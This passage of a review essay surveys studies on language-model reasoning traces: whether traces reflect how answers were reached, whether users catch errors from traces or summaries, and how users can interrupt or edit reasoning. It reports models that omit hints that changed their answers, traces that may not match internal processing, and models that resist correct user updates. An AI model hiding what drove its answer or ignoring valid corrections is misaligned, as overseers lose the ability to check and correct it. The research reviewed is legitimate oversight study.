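Their best evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), which trained small transformers to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded every move of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check each trace for errors. Models trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of those solutions followed a valid trace. Another model, trained on traces swapped between mazes so that each described a different maze from the one in the question, solved 83.3%, and none of its traces was valid. A model trained without any traces solved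 only 10.0%, so the intermediate text clearly helped, although it had nothing to do with the problem.

Further training on correct answers can help a model solve more problems but make its correct solutions less likely to have a valid trace. For a model trained on another type of maze, this further training raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

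These numbers also limit how strongly an error in a trace can indicate a wrong solution. On the familiar mazes, 2.3% of correct solutions followed an invalid trace. If every wrong solution had an invalid trace, finding an error would multiply the odds of a wrong solution by about 43. In a smaller training run, Valmeekam and colleagues tested mazes harder than any the model had seen, and 48.2% of the correct solutions followed an invalid trace. Finding an error on those mazes could at most roughly double the odds. An error in the trace would then be least informative on unfamiliar, difficult problems, where a user most needs a warning.

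The maze models are far smaller than commercial ones and imitate a single rigid format. The network may also be able to solve a maze of fixed size without meaningful written steps, so the results don't contradict the theory about long calculations. That theory has a gap too, because information can pass through a trace in a form that people can't read. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that some passages may be readable as reasoning, but they call this accidental and think it could fade with further training.

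A user can reasonably search a trace for calculations, sources and assumptions to check, because an error found this way is real even if the trace doesn't reflect what the model was doing internally. There is much less support for treating a trace without visible errors as a sign that the answer is right.

### What readers make of the text

Even a trace that reflects the model's process can mislead readers who misunderstand how its parts relate. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 graduates on this. The researchers took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 for school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Participants saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose which of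 the four had influenced it.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a scientific background or experience with AI. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% for Qwen-3's. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

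Participants had to predict how deleting a sentence would change the model's wording, which is very different from checking an answer. In one question, a runner does several 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began its next sentence differently. A reader could naturally choose the sentence that gives the distance instead. The study is good evidence that people can't reconstruct a model's process by reading its trace. The models had solved all of the problems correctly, so the study doesn't show whether people could find a mistake in the arithmetic. Testing that requires separate experiments on catching errors.

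### What a summary adds and removes

Summaries of reasoning traces are useful mainly because they are easier to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) divided 100 people into four groups and had each group rate one type of reasoning text on five-point scales. Raw DeepSeek-R1 traces scored 3.31 for helping readers understand the model's conclusion and 4.65 for mental demand, while summaries by GPT-4o-mini scored 4.53 and 2.87. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, not how well they actually did. When the researchers trained smaller models on the different texts, the raw traces produced the most accurate answers in all but one of the models, so text that helps a model does not necessarily help a person.

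A summary can also remove the detail that would have prompted a check. Studies of final answers show that they can omit important information that appears in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Young found keywords related to the hint in 93.0% of traces and in none of the answers. A summary of the trace could give users some of this information, but neither study measured how much.

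Anything missing from the trace will also be missing from a summary of it. At Young's average disclosure rate of 69.7%, a summary that kept nine out of ten mentions would show the decisive hint in about 63% of cases. The second model that writes the summary can also leave out a doubt or introduce an error, and the user can't check the summary against the original trace.

In the shop owner's case, a summary of the trace might read "Calculated the deadline and assumed that email counts as written notice" or "Reviewed the deadline and the notice requirements." The second is shorter and more reassuring, but it omits the assumption that would give her a reason to open the contract.

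## Whether reading the reasoning helps people catch errors

A trace or summary may show a doubtful step, but the reader still has to recognise it. To test whether seeing the reasoning helps readers catch errors, an experiment needs one group that sees only the model's answers and another that also sees the reasoning. Several experiments instead compare one kind of reasoning text with another, which can show which flaws readers notice but not whether they would have done better with the answer alone.

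### A direct test with exam problems

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had DeepSeek R1 answer mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited 125 high school graduates, who knew the basics of these subjects but would struggle to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

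One group of 25 saw only the problem and the answer. Four other groups of 25 also saw the full trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards, so they were not a record of how R1 had reached its answer. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, and the d′ calculated from these rates.

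| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures don't support either conclusion. With the full trace, people accepted nearly 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and their d′, which measures that ability, was slightly higher than with arguments for and against. With summaries, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of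 the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call "false trust", was 47.3% with the answer alone and between 40.9% and 43.9% in every other group. "Persuasive but not informative" best fits the one-sided argument, which made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

The figures don't prove that traces help, either. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. The d′ for the full trace is 0.42 higher than for the answer alone, but the 95% margin of error is about 0.5 either way. Acceptance of right answers rose by 15 points, barely more than the margin of 13. With arguments for and against, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 points, which is within the margin of 14. These margins treat all the judgements as independent, but each person made eight, so the true margins are probably wider.

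If these rates are roughly right, which display works better depends on how accurate the model is. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people judged about 60% of answers correctly with either the trace or the arguments for and against. If the same rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, people would judge 72% correctly with the trace, 66% with the arguments and 59% with the answer alone. The trace would do best because it mainly helps people accept right answers. People would still accept fewer wrong answers with the arguments for and against, which matters more when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

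The effect may also depend on whether the reader already knows how to solve the problem. When participants said they did not know how, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with the trace and 80.0% without it. A trace might therefore help people who cannot judge the answer on their own and distract people who can. These subgroups are even smaller than the main ones, so the pattern is only a hypothesis for further research to test.

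Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the full traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, although only the traces came from the process that produced the answer. The published figures imply that people accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, and about 53% and 22% when they found it unhelpful. They were therefore much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. Dissatisfaction with a trace might make people more careful, but they might also be dissatisfied because they spotted a mistake.

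### A larger test with logic problems

A larger experiment found no benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people in the United States worked on ten multiple-choice problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had a chat window beside the problems and had to consult the model at least once per problem. The researchers chose the problems so that the model got five of the ten right.

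| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The cleanest comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, because both used GPT-5. Their scores were almost identical, but the summary group trusted the system more. The summaries also didn't help people tell which of their own answers were right. In both groups, people were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The summaries therefore increased trust in the system without helping people catch its errors.

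The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full traces are not available, so this group used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller downloadable model. The two models got the same number of problems right, but the smaller one may have written less clearly or made different kinds of errors. People in this group also saw the model's final answer only if they clicked a button, and they could move on without clicking it. Fernandes and colleagues intended the button to encourage independent thought, and argue that, if anything, it should have helped people. But anyone who skipped it had to work out the model's answer from the trace. The experiment can't separate the effect of a long trace from the effects of the model and the button.

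All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most because it solved fewer problems, not because it rated itself more highly.

Participants described using the reasoning in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35.3% treated the model as their main source of answers, and 20.8% formed their own answer first and used the reasoning to test it. In the summary group, the shares were 27.5% and 28.6%. One participant said that when they disagreed with the model, they compared its reasoning with their own and changed their answer only if persuaded. But people who say they check the reasoning may not check it well. Across all groups, people who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

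The two experiments may have had different results because their participants differed in how well they could judge the answers without the reasoning. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not solve the exam problems, so the trace was nearly the only evidence they had. Participants in the logic experiment could weigh the answer options themselves, and all three groups scored above the model's five out of ten. Extra text was less useful to them and could take time away from the problem.

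### Which flaws readers notice

Neither of these experiments shows which kinds of mistakes readers catch. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture and a short text describing one social situation, along with the model's reasoning about whether someone's conduct was acceptable. The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors, then left some of it intact and edited the rest to remove a necessary step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The d′ values in the table measure how well they distinguished reasoning with each type of flaw from intact reasoning.

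| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, and an invented detail by checking it against the picture or the text, but a missing step gives them nothing to compare. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating. Six models that received the same question also had more trouble with missing steps, detecting 30% to 68% of them compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. When the researchers asked a model specifically about missing steps, it found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the intact reasoning. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the six models' own reasoning, according to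 an automated check that two people partly verified.

The experiment probably overstates how many flaws people notice in ordinary use, because everyone was asked directly whether there was an error. It also had no comparison group that didn't see the reasoning. But it shows that readers can find some kinds of flaw far more often than they raise false alarms.

Even so, most reports of flaws could be wrong if flaws are rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 traces contain a contradiction and the rest are sound. At the rates in this experiment, readers would report 69 of the flawed traces and about 140 of the sound ones, so only a third of their reports would be right. If the flaws were missing steps instead, just over a fifth would be right. A suspicious passage is therefore a good reason to check the answer rather than reject it outright.

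People who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read intact reasoning, averaging 4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale. People who noticed the flaw averaged 3.30. Park and colleagues suggest that people look less critically at reasoning when they like its conclusion. The data are compatible with this, but noticing a flaw could equally have made people disagree with the verdict. The questions were about right and wrong conduct, on which many participants would already have had an opinion.

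### The effect of a confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how confidently the same reasoning was worded. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the text used words such as "might", 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely". These averages seem to include the intact reasoning, since the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone average about 58%. Some of the decline could therefore come from fewer false alarms about intact reasoning. Confident wording made people less willing to report an error, but it's less clear how much it harmed their ability to recognise one.

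Another experiment kept statements of certainty separate from the reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people ask a simulated chatbot six factual questions. The researchers sometimes added a closing sentence expressing certainty or hesitation. Participants accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with the hesitant one. The researchers assigned the sentences without regard to accuracy, so they could not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

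The same experiment compared sound reasoning with reasoning that contained a planted error. Participants accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. This drop is evidence that people noticed flaws, but not that they caught wrong answers, because flawed reasoning can accompany a correct answer. In the published example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning begins by placing the city in California. A reader who rejected the answer for that reason would have spotted a real mistake and still made the wrong decision.

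Sun and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the reasoning appears. One group saw it with the answer, another after a short delay, and a third only after clicking a button. They found no significant difference, but with only about 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

People often use a model while knowing something relevant that they haven't told it. Their judgement should add most in these cases, but visible reasoning may make them use it less, according to Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people act as hiring managers and decide on 40 fictional candidates, and paid them a small amount for each correct decision. A formula determined the correct decisions from ratings of education, experience and personality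 fit, with fit counting most. Participants saw only education and experience for the first 20 candidates, and all three ratings for the other 20. The model never had the personality fit rating, and the researchers told participants so.

Participants made their own decision on each candidate, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one paragraph of it, and a third saw three paragraphs. The table shows how often their final decisions matched the model's recommendation, and how much their accuracy improved once they knew the third rating.

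| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the model, two ratings | Agreed with the model, three ratings | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One paragraph | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three paragraphs | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Every group gained from the extra rating, but the groups that saw reasoning stayed closer to the model and gained two or three points less. Part of this gap may be because those groups started out slightly more accurate and had less room to improve. According to the researchers, reasoning had slightly improved accuracy when people and the model had the same information because the model was better at the task than people were. The experiment provides evidence that reasoning can help by persuading people to follow a model that is better informed or more skilled, and that the same persuasion can hurt when the person knows more.

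The reasoning in this experiment was also more one-sided than a typical trace. The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini 2.5 Pro's original text. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the three-paragraph version and ruled out undecided-sounding conclusions in the short version. This resembles the one-sided argument in the exam experiment, which also raised acceptance of wrong answers. A trace that included uncertainty might have interfered less with participants' own knowledge.

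### Long traces, and tools for reading them

Most of these texts were short enough to read in a minute or two, whereas traces for difficult tasks can run to a hundred steps or more. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users a trace containing errors and asked how they would diagnose it. One started by judging the overall plan, another by going to the key assumptions and results, and another by looking for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. The users complained about length and missing summaries, and several lost track of which earlier statement a conclusion depended on, especially after the model had corrected itself. To decide whether a step was wrong, some searched the web or used their own knowledge.

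The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that divides a trace into sentences and identifies the earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims against web sources and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. In a diagram, it marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. In one session, a mathematics student used the tool on a 97-step trace. She started from the final answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Another user found that a model had presented a baseball statistic as uncertain at first and later as an established fact.

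These sessions show what the tool makes possible, but not that people catch more errors with it. Sixteen participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but there was no comparison group, and they were told to find where the reasoning had gone wrong. Someone relying on a model at work would not know there was a mistake to find. The automated detector also raises many false alarms. On 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces, it found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found fewer errors (65.8%), but 43.2% of its flags were correct. The designers accept the extra false alarms because users can dismiss a false alarm faster than they can search the whole trace for a missed error.

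High ratings are weak evidence that a display works. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested a simpler layout that divided solutions to school mathematics problems into self-contained steps, with links that highlighted the earlier steps each one used. Eighty people each judged four solutions, two right and two wrong, either in this layout or as ordinary step-by-step text. The new layout received higher ratings for ease of use and usefulness, but people using it judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new layout recognised at least one of the wrong solutions as wrong, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text.

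Repeating the context in every step made the new layout about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out its benefits. Both groups also did poorly for school mathematics, since guessing would give 50%. The model solves about 95% of the problems in this collection, so the ones it gets wrong may be unusually tricky. Still, a reader with pen and paper could have checked every step, and many people missed the errors. Schröppel cites an earlier experiment by Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche on data-analysis agents as evidence that showing a trace can improve how people work with a model, but the new study could not test this because it had no group that saw only the answer.

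### Why reasoning can persuade without informing

Researchers offer three main explanations for why people trust a model more after seeing its reasoning without catching more of its errors: fluency, anchoring and overload.

Readers can mistake fluency, the ease with which they take in a text, for understanding or for a sign that the content is sound. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on advice about personal problems, shows that a text needs little content to have this effect. In the experiment, 234 people described a bad habit and a recent upsetting situation to a chatbot. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the advice. The panel described what the chatbot intended to do, such as rely on evidence-based strategies, but gave no reasoning about the problem. GPT-4o wrote the advice from the same instructions in every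 group.

The statement about expertise raised the average rating for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. A statement about being supportive raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6. Neither statement significantly affected how competent the chatbot seemed. The group without a panel also did not have the five-second wait that some participants took as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. Cox and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the advice, so the experiment shows that empty text can raise trust but not that it causes over-reliance.

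The logic experiment gives some further support to the fluency explanation. Both kinds of reasoning made the system more interesting and enjoyable to use, and people who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate their scores more. Trust predicted little once Fernandes and colleagues accounted for enjoyment. But this is a correlation, and people may have enjoyed the task more because they thought it was going well. The correlation also can't explain why the full-trace group solved fewer problems.

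Anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, does not seem to fully explain the effect. If it did, making people commit to their own answer first should remove the effect. Everyone in the hiring experiment did so, and seeing the model's reasoning still increased their agreement with it. An explanation can evidently persuade people even after they have made up their minds.

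Overload occurs when a text contains more than a reader can keep in mind. The nine users of long traces described it, and so did about a tenth of the full-trace group in the logic experiment, one of whom asked the model to "dumb it down". Other results are less consistent with overload. The three groups in that experiment reported almost the same workload, between 44 and 46 out of 100, and in the hiring experiment one paragraph of reasoning had much the same effect as three. Perhaps people avoid overload by skimming, which would keep the effort low but also cause them to miss important lines.

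If people miss errors mainly because of overload, shorter text should help. If the main cause is fluency, a short, polished summary could mislead them as much as a long trace, or more. The summaries in the logic experiment did not measurably help people, which suggests that shortening the text is not enough.

### Where inspection is likely to work

Readers are most likely to catch an error when it leaves something visible in the text and they have something to compare the text with. Contradictions, invented details and wrong sums are visible, and readers can compare the text with a source document, a calculator's result or an answer they worked out beforehand. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues that is consistent with this. Explanations generally made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong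 ones.

People who can neither solve a problem nor look anything up may still benefit from a trace, mainly because it helps them accept correct answers. It is not reliable protection against wrong ones. In the exam experiment, these readers accepted more than half of the wrong answers even with the full trace.

None of these experiments tested experienced professionals reading about their own work, with their usual documents available and a real loss if they got it wrong. Inspecting the reasoning seems most promising for these readers. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts may trust their own knowledge more, or may instead find reasoning more convincing when it uses the language of their field.

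The shop owner with the card terminals can compare the model's reasoning with her contract, an advantage most participants lacked. But the reasoning omits the clause about recorded post, and readers notice omissions least.

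## Steering a model while it reasons

A reader who spots a doubtful step still has to get the model to abandon it. Steering means changing a model's course while it reasons or works. The fourth premise of the case for visible reasoning requires steering to succeed. Steering can fail because the product offers no way to intervene, or because the model carries on despite the user's intervention.

### Five ways to intervene

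The table lists the forms of steering from shallowest to deepest, using the shop owner who wants to cancel her card-terminal contract.

| Form | What she could do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halt the model and take its answer so far, or start again | The amount of reasoning |
| Adding an instruction | Write "notice must go by recorded post" while the model works | The information the model has, but not its earlier steps |
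| Answering a question | Reply when the model asks how notice must arrive | One gap that the model has noticed |
| Editing or deleting a step | Strike out the guess that an email is enough | The text that later steps build on |
| Rewriting a plan | Replace "send email" with "print letter" before an agent starts | The actions themselves |

ChatGPT has offered the second form since November 2025, according to *OpenAI Adds New Time Saving Feature to ChatGPT* (Mousicos, 2025). Users click "Update" while the model is working and add information, and the model adjusts its answer without starting again, according to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*. The reasoning effort control, which OpenAI (2026) mentions in its September release notes, sets how much the model reasons, not the direction of its reasoning.

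Some users want to edit the reasoning itself. In *Thinking details interruption*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT Pro customer describes watching the model make a bad assumption two minutes into rewriting a white paper, and asks for a way to delete that assumption. This would require access to the trace, which OpenAI withholds. People who run a downloadable model themselves can change any part of its trace before the model continues.

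### Interrupting a model and correcting the question

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested the two shallowest forms on mathematics and programming problems. They used open-weight models because closed models' APIs did not let them insert text into the reasoning.

When the researchers cut a model's reasoning short, its accuracy generally depended on how much reasoning it had completed. On hard problems, models that were stopped early often kept reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they put the reasoning in code comments. Asking a model to hurry did little harm on easy problems but cut accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones, because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer.

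The researchers tested corrections by changing a condition in each problem, letting the model start, and then supplying the right condition. In one programming problem, the altered version had a jury award scores from 0 to *y*, and the update corrected the range to 1 to *y*. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late. In roughly 80% of the resulting errors, the model questioned the update or kept to the problem as first given, even though it had been told to expect updates.

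Adding a short note after the update, written as if by the model and stating that it had verified the change, solved this on the easier mathematics problems but helped only partly on competition mathematics and programming. Every update in the experiment was correct, so the results don't show whether the note would also make the model accept a wrong one. It might well do so, since the note describes a check that nobody has made.

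Continuing after an update usually took less text than starting again, but that saving is small when a mistake would cost a year's rent. If the shop owner finds the clause about recorded post when the model is already far into its reasoning, she would probably do better to stop the model and ask again with both clauses.

### Hippo: a trace that users can edit

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets users answer questions and edit steps in the model's reasoning before they see its answer.

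1. DeepSeek-R1 receives the user's question and writes a trace.
2. GPT-4o divides the trace into topics and subtopics, which Hippo displays as a tree. The tree grows one branch at a time, and users can stop it at any point.
3. GPT-4o also marks passages where the user's preferences, experience or circumstances would help, such as "Wait, what is the user's budget?" Hippo pauses there for a reply, which the user can skip. It filters out questions that closely resemble earlier ones.
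4. Users can edit, add, delete or regenerate any step.
5. Hippo puts the edited text back where the model's own reasoning would stand, and DeepSeek-R1 writes an answer from it.
6. When the user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights steps with a similar meaning.

An early version paused at every step, which demanded too much attention. The later version can still pause in the wrong place, because the trace may be uncertain about something the user doesn't know either. When a neuroscientist asked how the brain consolidates memories, it paused where the trace was "a bit fuzzy" about a mechanism, but he had nothing to add.

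Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plain version that showed the trace as editable text. Each asked about a personal dilemma, such as whether to take over the finances of parents whose memory is failing. They then rated both on seven-point scales.

| | Plain editable trace | Hippo | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
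| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes, barely |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |

Hippo's pauses seem to explain much of its higher rating for control, since both versions allowed editing. With the plain version, only four people typed in anything of their own. One participant knew that editing was possible but did not know where to start. With Hippo, everyone answered questions at the pauses, but people rarely changed a step without a prompt.

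None of these ratings measures whether the decisions were good, and the dilemmas had no agreed right answer. Pang and colleagues do not claim that feedback made the answers more accurate. Seven people felt more cautious about Hippo's final answer and seven felt less cautious. One of the less cautious people reasonably trusted the answer to match the feedback they had given, but that feedback could still have been wrong.

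### Does editing work better than talking?

In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a model answers after the user corrects its step-by-step working, as if it were a document with tracked changes. Software shortens the text before the correction, highlights the correction and removes most of what follows. A second model condenses the result into a hint, which the main model uses to answer the original question again. The models in the main tests did not use extended reasoning, so the edited text was their visible working rather than a reasoning model's trace.

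The main model solved 54.2% of 20,000 hard science and mathematics problems at the first attempt. One correction raised the total to 74.9% when the feedback came as an edit and 65.2% when it came as an ordinary chat message, so edits fixed about 45% of the initial failures and chat messages about 24%. After four corrections, the totals were 86.7% with edits and 80.4% with chat messages.

A program with access to the reference solutions made almost all of these corrections. The figures therefore show how well a model uses corrections informed by the correct answer, not how well ordinary users can steer it. In a small user study, editing took 28% less time per correction and raised satisfaction from 7.1 to 8.5, but Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of participants.

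Their method can also distort what the user wrote. In a check of 617 edits, the condensed hint preserved the intended correction only 87.2% of the time. The main model fixed the error 89.0% of the time when the hint preserved the correction and 69.6% when the hint changed it. An editing mode based on this method is in an invited trial on SafeWork-R1, a Chinese model platform.

In *CO-FACTCHECKER*, Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets fact-checkers edit a reasoning model's trace. The system retrieves evidence about a claim, and the reasoning model writes a trace and a verdict, such as "mostly false". A fact-checker then comments in ordinary language, and a small editing model turns each comment into an edit that removes a step, changes a step, or adds guidance at the end of the trace. The reasoning model continues from the edited trace and gives a new verdict.

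The researchers compared this with ordinary conversation over up to three rounds of feedback. They scored the verdicts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and coverage. A language model with access to the published fact-check played the expert.

| | 987 general claims | 172 ambiguous claims |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Conversation | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Adding guidance to the trace only | 0.26 | 0.31 |
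| Full trace editing | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Feedback clearly helped, but the advantage of editing over conversation is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the four-point leads run from −0.04 to 0.12 for the general claims and from −0.001 to 0.14 for the ambiguous ones. With a larger model, the lead shrank to two points. Adding text to the end of the trace achieved half or more of the lead (third row), which suggests that removing and changing steps accounts for only part of it.

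Sahnan and colleagues offer a proof that editing can do better than conversation. Let L* be the lowest expected error after the wrong step is removed. Conversation only adds text, so the wrong step stays in the model's context. The proof assumes that if this step still influences the decision, it adds a penalty β > 0 to the expected error. Conversation then cannot get below L* + β, however good the feedback, whereas editing can reach L*. The conclusion follows, but the assumption already contains most of it. If a model can disregard a step after a correction, β may be close to zero. The proof also shows only that a better edited trace exists, not that the user or the editing model will find it.

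Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers tried both methods on 14 claims. They preferred editing overall, reported that it took less effort, and found the single edited trace more useful than several traces spread over a conversation. They rated the practical usefulness of working with the model at 3.3 out of 5. One participant took a couple of rounds to realise that the trace was changing in response to their comments. For another, the system misread a comment and made the wrong edit, and the reasoning was then hard to correct.

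Real users also have to find the error before they can correct it. In Schröppel's experiment with school mathematics problems, participants could comment on a faulty step, and the model kept the earlier steps and regenerated the rest. Among participants who recognised at least one wrong answer, feedback corrected an average of 36% of wrong answers with the new self-contained layout and 60% with ordinary text, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages fall to about 13% and 33% if participants who recognised no wrong answers are counted as zero.

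### When a user deletes a correct but unwelcome step

Suppose the model writes, while reasoning, that the contract may have a separate clause about how to deliver notice, and that the shop owner should check before sending an email. She wants to finish today, so she deletes the line. If the model accepts the deletion, its advice will reflect her mistake. If it restores the warning, she is safer, but she had less control than being able to delete the line led her to expect. Either way, she might feel in control, at least until she reads the answer.

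Models often recover from bad edits to their reasoning in mathematics. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine open-weight models, inserted errors or irrelevant text, and let each model continue. In one example, they added a false rule about multiplying by nine, and the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Most models nearly always recovered, and the two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps.

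This is evidence against assuming that β is large in every task. However, the experiment used only problems that all the models could already solve, and the errors were inserted, not made by the models themselves. A mathematics problem also contains the information a model needs to detect a bad step. But the shop owner never pasted the second clause, so nothing in the conversation contradicts her deletion.

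Rephrasing a reasoning trace can also reduce accuracy, even when the content stays the same. When von Recum and colleagues had another model do this, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. In ordinary traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 7.6% in the text that models wrote after the rephrasing. A user who edits out "wait" and "let me check" may therefore make the model less likely to catch its own errors.

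Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a user's wrong correction and then justify the result. Something close to this happens in one of their published examples from the conversational method, a question about the internal resistance of two power sources on a graph of voltage against current. The automated feedback first gives the correct rule, that a steeper line means a higher resistance, but reverses it in the next round. The model adopts the reversed rule and reaches the reference answer. With guidance from a person, it reaches the same answer using the correct rule, because it identifies the other line as the steeper one. Someone who checked only the final answer would count both corrections as successes, but the automated one would leave a false rule in the conversation.

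### When a user edits a step that the answer did not depend on

The opposite problem arises when a user's sound correction has no effect. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with two small models acting as agents. Each had to decide whether to move a log file, which was locked in one version of the task and unlocked in the other. After the model had finished reasoning, the researchers edited its statements about the state of the file. Measurements inside the model shifted towards the edited value, but the decision to move the file changed in only one case. The model had already written its plan, which the edit did not change.

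Text inserted earlier can matter more. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed hints in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models before they continued, and reports that the traces influenced the answers. An edit is therefore more likely to work if the model redoes everything that follows it. Schröppel's interface does this, and Deep Interaction removes most of the later text. In Hippo, editing one step of a finished tree leaves the other steps unchanged unless the user edits them too, so the old conclusion may remain further down the tree.

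Suppose the shop owner changes the guess about email to "notice must go by recorded post", but a later line still reads "Plan: email the supplier." Correcting the step may seem to give her control over the advice, but the advice may not change. Hippo's highlighting would not show whether her edit had worked, because it matches passages by meaning and does not trace which passages affect others. Asking the model is also unreliable, because its trace or explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

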